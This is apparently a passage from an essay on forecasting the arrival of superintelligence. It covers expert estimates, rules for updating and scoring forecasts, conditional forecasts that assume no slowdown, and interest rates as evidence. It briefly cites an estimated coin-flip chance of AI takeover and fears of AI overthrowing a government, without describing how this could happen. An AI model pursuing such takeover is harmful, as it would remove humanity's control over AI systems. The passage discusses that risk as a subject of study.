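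According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano thinks AI produced more mathematical advances in October than were made in the previous decade, and he asks what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He accepts that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power, but points out that companies are also putting far more money and attention into automating it. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

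This last figure is about losing control of AI, while the one in three is a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. If that forecast is right, the chance by the end of 2036 must be higher still, unless somebody slows AI down. Its deadline also falls within a year, which is rare for a claim this large. His other phrases, such as "material risk" within 6 to 18 months, would be much harder to score.

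Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the fear that AI could overthrow a government within six months an outlier. It reports that even among people who worry about such risks, the consensus is that the danger is more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

Patel himself forecasts superintelligence by 2030. He expects that a system one or two generations after GPT-6 will be good enough at AI research to lead to general human-level ability within another year.

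Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, expects slower progress than his former co-authors do. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, he gave a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 to AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A straight line between the last two dates gives about 55% by the end of 2036. He expects a further delay before AI actually does even half of those jobs, and gives only a 25% chance that the delay will be under three years. He calls the strength of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, since it might "go vertical" or fizzle out for lack of computing power.

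Thomas Kwa at METR tested how much the AI Futures model depends on its complexity by building a version with 8 parameters instead of 33. In February 2026, the simpler model predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, using deliberately conservative assumptions. This supports a forecast of large-scale automation of AI research by 2036 without relying on the original's boldest steps, though both models extrapolate from trends that might not last.

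### When a moving date is a good sign

A forecaster who handles evidence properly will often change her estimate, but she shouldn't expect it to rise or fall on average. Suppose she gives a superhuman AI researcher a 40% chance by the end of 2027, and METR is about to publish another report. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the report will show strong acceleration, which would raise her estimate to 68%, and a 70% chance that it won't, which would lower it to 28%. The average of the two, weighted by likelihood, is 40%. If it were 50%, she should say 50% now, because she would already expect the report to raise her estimate to that level on average.

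Mowshowitz made essentially this complaint about the reaction to METR's result. Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting an acceleration for months, so he asked people what they had expected METR to find. Anyone who had foreseen the result should have changed their forecast before November.

The rule holds for probabilities, but median dates can drift later without anyone making a mistake. Imagine a forecaster who gives an event the same chance every year and an even chance of happening within four years. If a year passes without the event, her median is still four years away, so the date moves back a year. The cases in which the event does happen balance this slippage. But her forecast implied only an 18% chance of ten years passing without the event, so after such a decade she should consider whether her yearly chance was too high. If nothing could make her reconsider it, her forecast has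 become unfalsifiable.

The size of the changes matters too. If a forecaster updates properly, the squared changes in her probability, through the day she learns the answer, should add up on average to p × (1−p), where p is her starting probability. For a start of 30%, that is 0.21. Someone who goes from 30% to 60%, then to 20% and then to 70% has already reached 0.50. One such total could be chance, but if she does this on question after question, she is overreacting to news.

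The AI Futures Project does fairly well by these standards. Its members have moved their dates both earlier and later, given reasons each time, and published a history of their AGI dates under a single definition. Three moves in a row towards earlier dates prove little, because three changes, each equally likely to go either way, would all go the same way a quarter of the time. The main difficulty is that the group keeps changing its headline milestone, from the intelligence explosion to the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher, so a reader who compares only the headlines can't calculate how far its probability of any one event has moved.

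Its November forecast can be checked at the end of 2027. Zvi, in *AI #194*, warns that if 2027 passes quietly, some people will declare everyone who worried about it discredited. He thinks the forecasters should lose some credibility, but only about as much as Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance, while others had given him almost none.

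How much a missed date should reduce trust in a forecaster depends on the probabilities she and others gave. Suppose one forecaster gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a sceptic gives it 5%. If it doesn't arrive, that outcome was 2.4 times as likely on the sceptic's view, which is mild evidence in the sceptic's favour. If it does arrive, that outcome was 12 times as likely on the first forecaster's view. Trust in the first forecaster should therefore fall somewhat if 2027 ends without one, and a good deal further after a second and third such year if she keeps saying 60%.

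It may be hard to tell whether the event has happened, because the definition depends on what a company would prefer, and no company is likely to fire its human researchers as a test. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, now only months away, has a similar weakness. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but its author had to work out what would count as success. He thought the prediction unlikely to come true and wished Anthropic had also said what people should expect to see before then.

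### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The November forecast and Christiano's one-in-three estimate both assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. That is a large assumption now that AI companies have begun to pause some training over safety concerns, and Lifland's group and Christiano are calling for a slowdown.

A conditional forecast has to be converted into an overall probability before it can be compared with a survey. Suppose a forecaster thinks a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and that a slowdown has a 25% chance. Her overall probability is three-quarters of 60% plus a quarter of 10%, or 47.5%, so quoting 60% as her overall forecast overstates her view.

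A forecaster whose predicted event fails to arrive could also use the condition as an excuse, pointing to any pause, however short, and saying that the forecast was never tested. She can prevent this by writing down beforehand what would count as a pause, such as a halt of at least six months at every leading company. Zvi reports that OpenAI has published a measure of how well its base models predict text and suggested that it could help to pace frontier development. Forecasters could use the same measure to check whether a pause had actually slowed progress.

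A short pause in AI development matters less to a ten-year forecast than to a one-year forecast. A six-month halt in 2027 could make a forecast for that year wrong, but it would delay an arrival in 2030 by only about six months. To delay it past 2036, governments or companies would have to hold AI back for most of a decade.

### What interest rates might show

In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using interest rates, rather than asking people, to test whether transformative AI is expected soon. People who expect AI to make them much richer soon, or to kill them, have less reason to save. Borrowers would then have to offer more to attract money, so long-term interest rates, after inflation, should rise. Rates were low at the time, and they concluded that financial markets weren't expecting transformative AI, good or bad, within about 30 years.

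The standard formula behind the test is, in its simplest form:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of death + growth in consumption

With impatience at 1%, growth at 2% and no unusual risk of death, the rate is 3%. If investors were certain that growth would jump to 30% a year in five years, the ten-year rate would be about 17%, an obvious rise. But if they gave such a jump a 15% chance, the ten-year rate would rise only to about 4.2%, and ordinary causes such as government borrowing can produce a change of that size. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect a singularity within ten years, but they are poor evidence that investors give it less than the 14% or so implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

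The test also assumes that investors have thought about the question and can profit from being right. Someone who expects a catastrophe can borrow and spend the money now, but lenders limit how much, and a bet that pays out after the catastrophe is worth nothing. People who fear losing their jobs to AI might save more, which would push rates down. Rates may also rise because AI companies borrow heavily to build data centres, even if AI never surpasses human intelligence.
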